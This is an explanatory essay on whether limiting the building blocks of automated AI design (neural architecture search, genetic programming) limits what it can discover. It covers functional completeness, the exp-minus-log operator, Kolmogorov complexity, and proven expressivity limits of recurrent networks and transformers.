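# Does restricting the building blocks of automated AI design limit what it can discover?

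## Automated AI design and three meanings of a limit

Automated AI design uses computer programs to design artificial intelligence systems. Its best-known branch, neural architecture search (NAS), looks for good structures for artificial neural networks, the layered mathematical functions behind most current AI. An older, related method, genetic programming, evolves whole computer programs by mutation, recombination and selection. Elsken, Metzen and Hutter (2019) write in *Neural Architecture Search* that, as far as they know, the first evolutionary method for designing neural networks dates from 1989. NAS became a mainstream research topic after Zoph and Le ran a search on 800 graphics processors for three to four weeks and in 2017 published competitive results on an image benchmark and a text benchmark.

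Every such program builds its candidates from a set of permitted operations, usually chosen by a person. A short list of simple operations might keep the designs simple, and an operation missing from the list might be missing from every design. Whether the list limits the program in these ways depends on which of at least three meanings of "limit" is used.

### The four parts of a design system

A neural network turns numbers into other numbers through connected layers. Each layer applies an operation to its input and passes the result on. Many of these operations contain numbers called weights, which training adjusts in many small steps using example data. A network's architecture specifies which operations it contains, how many there are, and where each one sends its output.

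A *primitive* is a basic operation that a design system may use. Examples include addition, a convolution (which slides a small filter across an image) and an attention layer (which combines information from different positions in a sequence). Researchers choose how basic to make the primitives. White, Safari and colleagues (2022) write in *Neural Architecture Search* that in nearly all popular search spaces for neural networks, a primitive is a bundle of three operations, of which only the middle one varies. Poli, Langdon and McPhee (2008), in *A Field Guide to Genetic Programming*, give the example of a floor-mopping robot whose primitives might include "move", "turn" and "swish-the-mop".

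A *composition rule* specifies how primitives may be joined into larger designs. The simplest rule for neural networks is the chain, in which each layer takes its input only from the layer before it. A looser rule lets a layer combine the outputs of any earlier layers, so information can skip part of the network. The looser rule allows branching designs that the chain rules out, so the composition rule can restrict what can be designed even when the available layers stay the same.

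The primitives and composition rules together define the *search space*, the set of all designs they allow. According to White and colleagues, common search spaces for neural networks contain from a few thousand to more than 10²⁰ architectures. If designs can be any size, a handful of primitives is enough to make the search space infinite.

The search method decides which candidates to try. It may sample at random, breed new candidates from good earlier ones, or use rewards to train a second program to propose better designs. The *evaluator* scores each candidate, and the scores guide the search. In genetic programming, it normally runs the candidate program on test inputs and compares the outputs with the desired ones. In NAS, the simplest evaluator trains each network and measures its accuracy on data held back from training. This takes a lot of computation, and much research goes into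 estimating accuracy with less.

### One cycle of search

Poli and colleagues work through a small run of genetic programming by hand. The goal is a program whose output matches x² + x + 1 for x between −1 and 1. The primitives are the variable x, random constants between −5 and 5, addition, subtraction, multiplication, and a "protected" division that returns 1 when the divisor is zero. Any operation can take any two expressions as inputs. A program's score is the sum of the absolute differences between its output and the target at 21 evenly spaced values of x, so lower is better and zero is perfect.

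The run begins with four random programs. Real runs typically use thousands.

| Program as written | What it computes | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| (x + 1) − 0 | x + 1 | 7.7 |
| 1 + (x × x) | x² + 1 | 11.0 |
| 2 + 0 | 2 | 17.98 |
| x × (−1 − (−2)) | x | 28.7 |

The next step, selection, chooses parents at random but favors programs with lower error, so even the worst program has some chance. In the book's run, the best program passes unchanged into the next generation. Mutation replaces the 2 in the third program with the randomly generated expression x ÷ x. The new program computes the constant 1, which lowers the error from 17.98 to 11.0.

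Recombination, or crossover, produces the other two programs by replacing part of one parent with part of another. The first crossover replaces x + 1 in the first program with x from the fourth, which gives x − 0 and an error of 28.7, no better than the worst of the original four. The second replaces one x in the second program with x + 1 from the first. The result is 1 + ((x + 1) × x), which equals x² + x + 1, so the error is zero and the run stops.

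Poli and colleagues call the example highly simplified and add that, in general, nothing guarantees an exact solution. The cycle carries over to neural networks with little change. Elsken and colleagues describe mutations that might add or remove a layer, or insert a connection that skips several layers. The system then trains the altered network, scores it and adds it to the population.

### Genotype and phenotype

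Two of the programs in this run, x × (−1 − (−2)) and x − 0, look different but compute the same function. Biologists describe this kind of difference with the terms genotype and phenotype, which go back to Wilhelm Johannsen in 1909. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Genotype/Phenotype Distinction* describes the genotype as a type of hereditary constitution, usually understood as DNA, and the phenotype as a set of characteristics such as size, shape or metabolic activity.

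In automated design, a candidate's *genotype* is its written form, and its *phenotype* is the behaviour or structure that the genotype produces. *On the Nature of the Phenotype in Tree Genetic Programming* (Banzhaf and Bakurov, 2024) distinguishes the structure that the genetic operators manipulate (the genotype) from the structure that determines the output (the phenotype). In genetic programming, many genotypes normally produce the same phenotype, partly because evolved programs accumulate code that does not affect what they compute.

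The distinction matters because variation acts on the genotype while the evaluator scores the phenotype. The two programs for x have the same error, so selection treats them equally, but the same kind of mutation can turn them into different programs. If a mutation changes the multiplication sign in x × (−1 − (−2)) to a plus, the program becomes x + 1 and its error drops to 7.7. Changing the operator in x − 0 cannot produce x + 1, because the alternatives x + 0, x × 0 and x ÷ 0 compute x, 0 and (with protected division) 1.

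The distinction also matters for restrictions, because a rule about primitives restricts genotypes, while the person imposing it usually cares about phenotypes. If someone removes the constants 0 and 1 from the list above, programs can still compute both, because x − x is always 0 and x ÷ x is always 1. Poli and colleagues mention these expressions as a convenience, since they give evolution an easy route to two important constants, but they would be a loophole for anyone who wanted to exclude those constants.

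### What a limit can mean

White and colleagues define the basic problem of NAS in a way that helps to pull the three meanings apart. Given a search space A, a dataset, a training procedure and a budget t of time or computation, the goal is to find within t the architecture a in A that performs best after training. In symbols, the search tries to

minimise L_val(w\*(a), a) over all a in A, where w\*(a) = argmin_w L_train(w, a).

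The symbol w stands for the weights, L_train for the error on the training data and L_val for the error on held-back data. The second half of the line means that each architecture is evaluated with the weights it gets from training. Removing a primitive changes A, but the effect on the final system also depends on t and on the training.

**What is expressible.** A design or function is *expressible* if it has at least one representation in the search space, whatever its length. A design with no representation is like the pitch halfway between C and C sharp on a piano, which no amount of practice can produce because there is no key for it. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) defines expressibility formally for yes-or-no questions: a class of functions expresses a problem if some function in the class gives the right answer for every input. This definition does not require that anyone could find the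 function. Expressibility also depends on the class, since the class of all functions trivially contains every answer.

Limits of this kind can be absolute. For example, Poli and colleagues point out that no finite combination of the four arithmetic operations, x and the constants 0, 1 and 2 equals the exponential function. They add that an approximation can often be close enough for the user's purpose, so even a proven limit on exact expression may matter little in practice.

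A design is **reachable** if a given search method is likely to find it within a given budget. For example, the right combination for a six-digit padlock is one of a million, but a thief who tries one every three seconds for ten minutes will get through only 200, which gives a 1 in 5,000 chance of finding it. Reachability depends on the design, the method and the budget, so a faster computer or a cleverer method can change it while the list of primitives stays the same.

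Spector and McPhee (2017), in *Expressive Genetic Programming*, make the same distinction when they warn that a computation can be possible in a language without being easy for evolution to discover. Some functions can be far more common among programs than others. Hu, Ochoa and Banzhaf (2022), in *Phenotype Search Trajectory Networks for Linear Genetic Programming*, studied programs of six instructions that take three true-or-false inputs and return one output. There are 6.4 × 10¹³ such programs but only 256 possible functions. In a random sample of a billion programs, almost 109 million computed the constant "false", while one of the functions later used as a search target turned up 772 times. Seventeen functions did not turn up at all. In the small settings that *The Inefficiency of Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression* (2024) examines, evolutionary search visited only a small fraction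 of the distinct expressions and kept re-evaluating equivalents of ones it had already tried.

**What the finished system can do.** An architecture fixes the form of a neural network, and training then selects one of the many functions that form permits. For example, two phones with identical keyboard software can end up completing sentences in different languages, one in Welsh and the other in Turkish, because they have learned from different text. A list of layers doesn't specify tasks such as translation or chess, so a reader can't tell from the list whether the trained network can do either.

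Training can also fall short of what a design permits. *Constructive Bounds for the Topological Expressivity of Neural Networks* (2026) proves that networks with certain abilities exist, but notes that gradient descent, the standard method of training by reducing error in small steps, may not consistently reach them. From a given starting point, a network can typically learn fewer functions than it can express.

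These limits can move in opposite directions. Removing a useless primitive shrinks the search space, which may help the search find a good design it would otherwise have missed.

### Why people restrict primitives

Most restrictions have had this practical purpose. White and colleagues describe a trade-off in designing a search space. A small space with many hand-picked decisions makes a good architecture easier to find, while a large space of more primitive parts takes longer to search but leaves room for something truly new. In a preliminary experiment for *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026) made every operation in a network replaceable. This gave up to about 10⁹⁰ configurations, so they switched to replacing larger blocks. Much of NAS had already restricted its search in a similar way, looking only for a small module that the final network repeats.

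Restriction also keeps candidates valid. Crossover joins pieces of programs without checking that they fit, so the result can add a number to a "true" or divide by zero. Genetic programmers avoid this by choosing primitives that all accept and return the same type of value, and by giving operations that can fail a safe default. Protected division, for example, returns a set value when the divisor is zero. Alternatively, they write a grammar that permits only well-formed combinations.

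Designers may also constrain a search in the hope of getting predictable results. An engineer who knows that the answer must be periodic can fix the form a × sin(b × t) and let evolution choose only a and b. Poli and colleagues note that constrained systems often produce results that people find easier to understand, and proposals to restrict primitives for safety rest on a similar hope. But Poli and colleagues also warn that every constraint system carries biases. Adding or removing a few functions can have large, unintended effects, and a constraint may block the intermediate forms through which a search would have reached a good design. Elsken and colleagues similarly note that building human knowledge into a NAS search space may prevent the search from finding components that go beyond that knowledge.

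### Why the question matters now

For most of the history of NAS, people wrote the list of primitives by hand and the search could not change it. Language models have loosened this restriction because they can write program code. Jeong and colleagues call the space of architectures that such a model can reach by writing code "essentially unbounded". *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) describes a minimal case, a prototype by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which a language model edits a training script, runs it for five minutes, reads the score, and keeps or reverts the change. The prototype still follows the old cycle of proposing, scoring and selecting, but it isn't limited to a short list of layers.

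Researchers already use such systems. In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) let one run 1,773 experiments on a single family of architectures. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) organises several artificial researchers into a team for similar work. In *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures*, Pepe, Lin and colleagues (2026) present their system as a step toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. If a restricted list of building blocks reliably limited what such systems could discover, whoever wrote the list would have a simple way to control that process. However, people no longer always write the list themselves. In Jeong and colleagues' system, the language model writes it, and a conventional search then explores the alternatives.

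## What a set of primitives can express

A short list of primitives can generate a very large set of functions, because the output of one operation can be the input of another. The *closure* of a list is the set of all functions that can be built by composing its members, using each as often as needed. If designs can be any size and any output can feed any input, a function is expressible exactly when it is in the closure. A list is *functionally complete* when its closure contains every function of the relevant kind. Shortening a list does not change what can be expressed as long as the shorter list is still functionally complete.

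### Building logic from AND, OR and NAND

The simplest examples are functions that take true-or-false inputs and return true or false. AND returns true when both its inputs are true, OR returns true when at least one is, and NOT reverses its single input. Suppose a designer may use only AND and OR gates. If every input to the circuit is true, each gate in the first layer returns true, and so does each gate in every later layer, including the one that produces the output. NOT must return false when its input is true, so no circuit of ANDs and ORs can compute it, however many gates it has.

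If the designer also has the constants true and false, the argument just given no longer holds, because the circuit can now contain a false, but the designer still can't build NOT. Changing an input of AND or OR from false to true never changes the output from true to false. The same is therefore true of any circuit built from them, whereas the output of NOT must change from true to false when its input changes from false to true.

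NAND, which returns false only when both inputs are true, escapes both arguments. It builds the other three gates as follows:

- NOT x = x NAND x
- x AND y = (x NAND y) NAND (x NAND y)
- x OR y = (x NAND x) NAND (y NAND y)

With NOT, AND and OR, a designer can build any truth table. For each row whose output should be true, the designer writes an AND expression that is true only in that row, then joins these expressions with OR. For example, "exactly one of x and y" (XOR) becomes (x AND NOT y) OR (NOT x AND y). NAND alone can build NOT, AND and OR, so it is functionally complete, meaning it can also build any truth table. AND and OR together are not functionally complete because they cannot build NOT, so NAND alone is less restrictive than the two of them.

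### Post's theorem

The logician Emil Post found a test that settles the matter for any list of true-or-false functions. Pelletier and Martin (1990), in *Post's Functional Completeness Theorem*, give a proof in modern notation. The test uses five properties that a function may have:

- It *preserves 0* if it returns false whenever all inputs are false.
- It *preserves 1* if it returns true whenever all inputs are true.
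- It is *monotone* if changing inputs from false to true never changes the output from true to false.
- It is *self-dual* if reversing every input always reverses the output.
- It is *affine* if each input either never matters or always matters, so that flipping it flips the output in every case.

| Function | Preserves 0 | Preserves 1 | Monotone | Self-dual | Affine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
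| OR | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| NOT | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| XOR | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Constant true | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| NAND | no | no | no | no | no |

By Post's theorem, a list of functions is functionally complete if and only if, for each of the five properties, at least one function in the list lacks it. In the table, the rows for the chosen functions must together have a "no" in every column. AND and NOT form a complete list. AND and XOR both preserve 0, so a list of only those two is incomplete. Adding the constant true completes it, because x XOR true equals NOT x.

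Half of the proof generalises the argument about AND and OR. Pelletier and Martin show that all five properties are "upwards inherited", meaning that if every function on the list has the property, so does every function composed from them. NOR, which returns true only when both inputs are false, has none of the five, so a list whose members share any of the properties cannot produce it. The other half starts with five functions, each lacking a different property. Pelletier and Martin use these to construct NOT, then the two constants, then a two-input function whose truth table contains an odd number of trues. Any such function, combined with NOT, generates all the rest.

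The same kind of argument works outside logic. A calculator that starts from even numbers and has only plus and times keys will never display 7, because sums and products of even numbers are even. Proving a strict limit this way requires a property that every permitted primitive has, that composition preserves, and that the function being ruled out lacks. Membership in the closure always meets these conditions, but it only works as a test if someone already knows what the closure contains. Evenness is useful because anyone can check it. The limit also depends on the exact set of primitives. With a division key, the calculator can get 3 from 6 ÷ 2, and then 7 from 3 + 4.

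### One operation for a scientific calculator

Scientific calculators have many keys, and mathematicians have long known that some are redundant. Odrzywołek (2026), in *All elementary functions from a single operator*, set out to find how far the list could shrink. The starting list had 36 items: eight constants and variables, twenty functions of one input (such as the sine and the square root) and eight operations on two inputs (such as addition). A computer program removed items and tested whether the remainder could rebuild them. The exponential, the natural logarithm and subtraction turned out to be enough. Odrzywołek then searched through candidate single operations and found

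eml(x, y) = exp(x) − ln(y),

which generates the whole list when combined with the constant 1. The exponential is immediate, because ln(1) = 0 and so eml(x, 1) = exp(x). The logarithm takes three applications:

ln x = eml(1, eml(eml(1, x), 1)).

*Hardware-Efficient Neuro-Symbolic Networks with the Exp-Minus-Log Operator* (2026) verifies this formula by working outward from the innermost term, eml(1, x), which is e − ln x. Applying eml(·, 1) to that gives exp(e − ln x), or exp(e)/x. The outermost step subtracts its logarithm from e, giving e − (e − ln x) = ln x.

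Addition is longer. Carney (2026), in *Inexpressibility in Exp-Minus-Log*, writes it out in full, and the construction has four stages:

1. eml(1, eml(x, 1)) = e − x.
2. The formula for the logarithm turns this into ln(e − x).
3. eml(ln(e − x), eml(y, 1)) = e − x − y.
4. eml(1, eml(e − x − y, 1)) = x + y.

The complete expression has 19 symbols, counting each eml, 1 and variable, which matches the shortest length Odrzywołek found by direct search. Multiplication takes 17. Replacing eml(x, 1) and eml(y, 1) with x and y gives ln x + ln y, and taking the exponential of that sum gives the product. A prototype compiler that mechanically translates ordinary formulas produces longer versions of both, with 27 symbols for addition and 41 for multiplication. Its expression for π has 193.

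These lengths matter when searching for a formula. On the original calculator, x + y has three symbols, and only 3,712 expressions have that length. With eml and the leaves 1, x and y, it has 19 symbols, and about 287 million expressions have that length. Both systems can express addition, but a search by increasing length has to check far more candidates in the smaller one.

### What "all elementary functions" leaves out

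The title of the paper caused an argument, because mathematicians often use "elementary function" in a wider sense that includes the solutions of all polynomial equations. In *Not all elementary functions can be expressed with exp-minus-log*, the programmer Robert Smith proves that EML cannot express the solutions of a general fifth-degree equation. The proof tracks how a function's values change when its inputs travel around a loop in the complex plane. The square root of z, for instance, changes sign after one trip around zero. The rearrangements these loops cause form a group. Exponentials, logarithms and subtraction can produce only what mathematicians call solvable groups. Loops can rearrange the five solutions of the general equation in all 120 possible ways, and the group of those rearrangements is not solvable. An older proof by Vladimir Arnold, which Goldmakher presents in *Arnold's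 Elementary Proof of the Insolvability of the Quintic*, rules out a general formula for the fifth-degree equation made from arithmetic, roots, trigonometric functions and exponentials.

Carney proves a different limit, which is that EML can build only computable numbers from the constant 1. A number is computable if some program can calculate it to any desired precision. Chaitin's constant, the probability that a randomly chosen program eventually halts, is not computable, so EML cannot express it. This is not much of a restriction, since no list of operations that an ordinary computer can carry out could build an uncomputable number either.

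Odrzywołek returned to these objections in *Diversity of EML-type operators* (September 2026) and restated the claim in its narrower form, that EML covers the functions on a scientific calculator. The paper also explains why EML needs complex numbers in its intermediate steps. The mathematician G. H. Hardy had proved that real exponentials, real logarithms and arithmetic can never produce the sine, because functions built from them eventually stop oscillating and the sine never does. Complex numbers make it possible, since sin x = (exp(ix) − exp(−ix))/2i. The functions that a set of operations can express therefore depend on the kind of numbers allowed in the intermediate steps as well as on the operations themselves.

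The number of primitives is a poor measure of what a set can express, as another example in the follow-up shows. It builds on a construction by Martin Goldstern for packing several operations into one, here called star. To add x and y, one writes star(star(−1, x), y). The code −1 makes the inner star compress x into a number between 10 and 11. When the outer star receives a first input in that range, it unpacks x and adds y. The codes −2, −3 and −4 select subtraction, multiplication and division in the same way. A single primitive can thus contain several operations. EML is a more surprising result because it is a short, smooth formula without separate operations packed inside it.

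### Recovering a formula by training

Odrzywołek also tested whether a program could find EML formulas from data. The method starts with a full binary tree of eml operations in which every input is a weighted sum α + βx + γf, where f is the output of the branch below. Setting one weight to 1 and the others to 0 selects the constant, the variable or the branch. Training first reduces the error, then pushes the weights towards 0 or 1, and rounding them gives an exact formula. The targets were compositions of eml, so the trees could express them.

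From random starting weights, training recovered the target in 100% of runs at depth 2, about 25% at depths 3 and 4, and under 1% at depth 5. At depth 6, it failed in all 448 attempts. Odrzywołek then started from the correct weights with random noise added, and every run returned to the correct formula, even at depths 5 and 6. Solutions therefore existed at these depths, but training rarely got close enough to find them from a random start. The EML formula for multiplication has depth 8, so these results suggest that training from random weights would be very unlikely to rediscover it.

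Gupta and LaGrow (2026), in *Architecture-Induced Recoverability Bias in Differentiable Symbolic Regression*, distinguished the formulas a tree can represent from those that training recovers. They compared trees of the same depth that differed in where the variables x and y could enter. One design allowed x to enter at every level, while another allowed both variables only at the bottom. The freer design could represent every formula available to the more restricted one. For one target, however, the freer design succeeded in none of its 64 runs, while the restricted design succeeded in 99.6% of its 256. A lack of expressive power cannot explain this difference, but the architecture alone doesn't explain it either, because the two designs used different schemes for choosing starting weights. When both branches below a target's top operation had equal depth, training failed to recover the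 target with every design tested, across 3,776 runs.

Their test on the Shockley diode equation, a standard equation for an electronic component, reversed the result. In EML form the equation is eml(x, e), which needs x as the left input of the top operation. The restricted design could not supply it, because x entered only at the bottom and none of the formulas that fit in between equals x, so it failed in all 32 runs. The freer design succeeded in 18. Although EML is complete and the missing formula is very short, the restricted design's composition rule and fixed depth made the formula impossible to express.

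*EML Trees Are Universal Approximators* (2026) proves that a version of EML with adjustable parameters can approximate a broad class of smooth functions as closely as desired, but the proof does not address whether training can find those approximations. In the September follow-up, Odrzywołek concludes from Gupta and LaGrow's experiments that the limiting factor is how hard the optimisation is. He lists five related operators, such as exp(x)/ln(y) with the constant e, in the hope that one will train more easily.

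### From formulas to programs

John Koza, who popularized genetic programming in the early 1990s, asked for two properties in a set of primitives, closure and sufficiency. His "closure" differs from the one above and requires every primitive to accept any value that any other primitive might return. The protected division in the worked example from Poli and colleagues serves this purpose. Closure in Koza's sense ensures that programs run, but it doesn't ensure that the primitives can express a particular function. For example, AND and OR satisfy it but cannot produce NOT.

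A set of primitives is sufficient for a problem if its closure contains a solution. Addition and multiplication, with x and the constant 1, are sufficient for x² + x + 1 but not for an exact exponential. A functionally complete set is sufficient for every problem of the relevant kind, but most sets come without that guarantee, and a designer who does not yet know the solution may have no way to check whether a set is sufficient. Someone who wants to block a capability must instead prove that the closure contains no solution.

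The usual standard of completeness for programs is Turing completeness, the ability to carry out any algorithm given enough memory and time. Ordinary genetic programming doesn't meet it, because its programs are trees, and a tree without loops performs at most a fixed number of operations, however large the input. Teller (1994), in *Turing completeness in the language of genetic programming with indexed memory*, proved that genetic programming becomes Turing complete if its programs are run repeatedly and can read and write indexed memory, a numbered row of cells. The cells can serve as the tape of a Turing machine, the simple abstract computer that defines the standard, and each pass through the tree carries out one step of the machine. A loop-free program that runs only once still stops after a fixed number of operations, even with indexed memory.

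Yabuki and Iba (2003) reached Turing completeness without adding any operation to the set of primitives. They changed only the composition rule, joining several trees into a recurrent network, in which outputs can return as inputs. They used this network to evolve programs that classify strings of symbols. A limit that depends on the absence of loops therefore no longer holds if any part of the surrounding system runs the program again on its own results.

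One-instruction computers take the reduction further. A well-known example uses the instruction "subtract and branch if less than or equal to zero", or subleq. The instruction subleq a, b, c subtracts the number in cell a from the number in cell b, stores the result in b, and jumps to instruction c if the result is not positive. If c is the next instruction, subleq only subtracts. To add 5 to 7, a programmer uses a spare cell Z that contains 0. Subtracting 5 from Z gives −5, subtracting Z from 7 gives 12, and subtracting Z from itself resets it to 0. Programmers have written an operating system for subleq that includes a media player and a painting tool. Given unlimited memory, subleq is Turing complete, so by Rice's theorem no general procedure can decide non-trivial questions about what its programs compute.

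### What removing a primitive costs

In a Turing-complete language, then, removing a primitive often makes nothing inexpressible, but it can make programs longer. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a piece of data s in a language L, written K_L(s), is the length in bits of the shortest program in L that outputs s. The *invariance theorem*, a basic result of the 1960s, relates this length in different languages. For any two universal languages A and B there is a constant c such that

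|K_A(s) − K_B(s)| ≤ c for every s.

"Universal" here requires slightly more than Turing completeness. For every other language, a universal language must have a fixed interpreter to which programs in that other language can be attached without becoming longer. The proof uses these interpreters. To output s in language B, one can take the shortest program for s in A and put an interpreter for A, written in B, in front of it. The interpreter's length doesn't depend on s, so c can be the length of this interpreter or of the one for B written in A, whichever is longer.

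Let B be A with one primitive removed. As long as B is still universal, removing the primitive lengthens the shortest program for any output by at most c bits. If c is 2,000 and the shortest program was a million bits long, it grows by at most 0.2%. Programs that never used the primitive don't need to grow.

This guarantee depends on being able to write something once and use it repeatedly, which formula trees don't allow. Each addition in EML takes 17 symbols besides its two inputs, so a sum of ten variables grows from 19 symbols on an ordinary calculator to 163 in EML. Formulas can grow much faster when a replacement uses its inputs more than once. The formula for XOR given earlier contains each input twice, so in a chain of 20 nested XORs the innermost expression would appear about a million times.

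Even a constant increase in program length can decide whether a search succeeds. Suppose that the shortest program for some task has 40 bits. A search that tests a million strings per second can try all 40-bit strings in about 13 days. If removing a primitive adds 20 bits, there are 2²⁰ times as many strings to test, and the search takes about 36,500 years. Under the invariance theorem, 20 bits is a negligible constant, and it would be negligible for a program of a million bits. But it can put a 40-bit program out of reach of a search with a fixed budget. These figures assume that the search tries every string and that only the shortest program will do. In practice, many longer programs may compute the same function, and a good evaluator can steer the search towards them.

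## Restrictions that provably limit a neural network

A functionally complete set of gates can build any truth table because the designer can keep adding gates. A neural network, however, has the same number of layers whether the input has ten items or ten thousand, so some restrictions on its operations strictly limit what it can compute. One of the clearest such limits depends on whether a single number may be negative.

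### Telling odd from even

The *parity* of a string of zeros and ones is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. Computing it is like keeping track of a light switch that each 1 flips and each 0 leaves alone. A *recurrent network* suits the task because it reads one item at a time and updates a memory as it goes. In the simplest linear version, the memory is a single number h, and the update at step t is

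h(t) = a(x(t)) h(t−1) + b(x(t)),

where x(t) is the item just read. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, give values that solve parity: a(0) = 1, b(0) = 0, a(1) = −1 and b(1) = 1, with h starting at 0. A 0 then leaves h unchanged, and a 1 replaces h with 1 − h. On the input 1, 0, 1, 1 the network does the following:

| Step | Item read | Update | Memory |
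|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 × 0 + 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 × 1 + 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 × 1 + 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 × 0 + 1 | 1 |

The input contains three ones, so 1 is correct. The method works for inputs of any length because the memory only ever holds 0 or 1.

Now suppose that a must lie between 0 and 1, and that the input is a long run of ones. With a = 0.5 and b = 1, the memory goes 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and onwards towards 2. Each change is half the previous one, so a computer that stores numbers to a fixed precision soon stores the same value at every step, while the correct answer keeps switching. The same eventually happens with any other a below 1. With a = 1, the memory can count the ones, and a later layer could check whether the count is odd. But a count of up to t takes log₂(t + 1) bits to store, so any fixed number format eventually runs out of room. The network is limited because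 multiplying by numbers that are never negative cannot reverse a sign, however many times it is repeated, just as the calculator could only show even numbers.

Real networks had this restriction. Mamba, a recurrent design from 2023, computes a as the exponential of a negative number, so a always lies between 0 and 1. Grazzi and colleagues replaced a with 2a − 1, which lies between −1 and 1, without increasing the computation required. The change uses only multiplication and subtraction, so a list of permitted primitives that already contained both would need no additions.

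### From a single number to a matrix

In practice the memory is a list of numbers, and a matrix A takes the place of a. The relevant property of A is its eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches, shrinks or reverses directions that it does not otherwise turn. Earlier work had shown that diagonal networks such as Mamba, in which each number in the memory has its own multiplier, cannot solve parity if the multipliers are all positive. Grazzi and colleagues proved more generally that a linear recurrent network with finite precision and finitely many layers can solve parity at every length only if at least one of its matrices has an eigenvalue that is neither zero nor a positive real number. The proof does not rely on any unproved assumption.

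A second theorem in the same work shows that to recognise runs of ones whose length is a multiple of m, where m is not a power of two, a layer's matrices or their products must have a complex eigenvalue. When m is three, for example, the memory must return to its starting value after three steps. Multiplying by −1 returns it after two, and no real multiplier does so after exactly three. A rotation by a third of a turn does, and its eigenvalues are complex. Diagonal and triangular matrices with real entries cannot produce a complex eigenvalue, because products of triangular matrices are also triangular and their eigenvalues are their real diagonal entries.

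DeltaNet, another linear recurrent design, uses matrices of the form I − βkkᵀ, which rescale the memory along one direction k and leave everything at right angles to k unchanged. Such a matrix is a reflection when β = 2, but the original DeltaNet restricts β to between 0 and 1. Doubling that range allows reflections. Two reflections in a row make a rotation by twice the angle between the mirrors, so mirrors at 60 degrees give the required third of a turn. Grazzi and colleagues proved that networks built from products of enough such matrices can recognise every *regular language*, meaning every yes-or-no question about strings that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can answer. In the worst case, though, their construction needs a number of layers exponential in the number of states.

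*DeltaProduct* (Siems, Carstensen and colleagues, 2025) makes the number of these factors adjustable. Its network multiplies n DeltaNet-style matrices for each item it reads. One reflection can swap two objects, and a rearrangement that moves n + 1 objects takes at most n swaps, so a single layer can follow any sequence of rearrangements that each move at most n + 1 objects. Running time grows in proportion to n.

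### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Most language models are *transformers*, networks built mainly from attention layers. A transformer processes all positions of the input together, one layer after another, instead of updating a memory item by item. This makes it fast on parallel hardware, but it also means that the number of layers determines the length of the longest chain of dependent operations in one pass.

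Researchers describe the resulting limit with a class of logic circuits called TC⁰. These circuits can use AND, OR and NOT gates, as well as threshold gates, which return true when at least k of their inputs are true. Gates can have any number of inputs. A problem is in TC⁰ if such circuits can solve it for every input length, using a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the length and a number of layers that does not grow with the length.

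Parity is in TC⁰. For four inputs, threshold gates can detect an odd total by checking whether it is at least 1 but not at least 2, or at least 3 but not at least 4. Longer inputs need more gates but the same few layers. The sign restriction on Mamba is therefore different from the limit described by TC⁰, and a network can be subject to both.

In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) proved that Mamba and its older relative S4 can solve only problems in TC⁰, a limit two of them had already proved for transformers. The result was surprising because recurrent designs had seemed well suited to step-by-step tasks. They wrote the recurrence as one sum, in which each input is multiplied by all the matrices that come after it. Mamba's matrices are diagonal, so these products split into separate products of ordinary numbers, which threshold circuits of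 fixed depth can compute. S4 uses the same matrix at every step, so its products are powers of one matrix, which these circuits can also compute. *The Computational Limits of State-Space Models and Mamba* (2024) reaches the same bound for Mamba.

The theorem of Merrill and colleagues allows the number of bits per number to grow with the logarithm of the input length. That is enough to store a count, so the finite-precision argument about parity does not apply. The theorem also covers negative multipliers, so Mamba with the repaired range is still in TC⁰, even though it can solve parity.

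Tracking five objects through a series of swaps seems to lie outside TC⁰. Suppose that balls 1 to 5 lie in a row, and someone swaps positions 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 4 and 2. Ball 5 ends up in position 3. Solving this for any series of swaps means composing rearrangements from the same group of 120 that stops EML from solving the general fifth-degree equation. Merrill and colleagues show that more familiar problems contain this one, such as evaluating a program that swaps variables, or following people in a story who trade coins. They prove the same for chess when the record of each move gives only the starting and finishing squares. A fixed sequence of twelve moves can swap two pieces, so a chess record can encode any series of swaps. Standard chess notation also names the piece, which may make the task easier.

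An ordinary nonlinear recurrent network can follow the five objects with one layer, however long the series. Merrill and colleagues also show that a linear one can do so if its update matrix can depend freely on the item read and need not be diagonal. The composition rule matters here because a diagonal matrix prevents the numbers in the memory from mixing during the update.

### The conjecture behind the limit

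The proof that no transformer can follow the five objects in one pass assumes that constant-depth threshold circuits (TC⁰) cannot solve every problem in a class called NC¹. NC¹ contains TC⁰ and consists of the problems that circuits with two-input gates can solve when their depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. The five-object problem is complete for NC¹, so if constant-depth threshold circuits could solve it, they could solve every problem in NC¹, and the two classes would be equal. Most complexity theorists believe that the classes differ, but nobody has proved it. According to Merrill and colleagues, no problem solvable in polynomial time has been proved to lie outside TC⁰.

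The conjecture remains open after a year in which AI systems settled many old questions in the field. As of October 7, the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) groups results by an unreleased OpenAI model under 40 headings in theoretical computer science, and none of the headings is for a separation of TC⁰ from NC¹. In November, Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, a famous separation for circuits that add and multiply. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow writes in a blog post, Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), that the proof does not supply a technique for separating the traditional classes. A later post, Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), uses the larger question of whether P equals NP to explain why such proofs are hard. Proving that P and NP differ requires showing that every efficient algorithm fails, including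 every possible setting of a neural network's weights.

If the conjecture were false, transformers would not necessarily have the ability, because the theorem places them inside TC⁰ without showing that they can compute everything in it. The same holds for Mamba.

### What training finds

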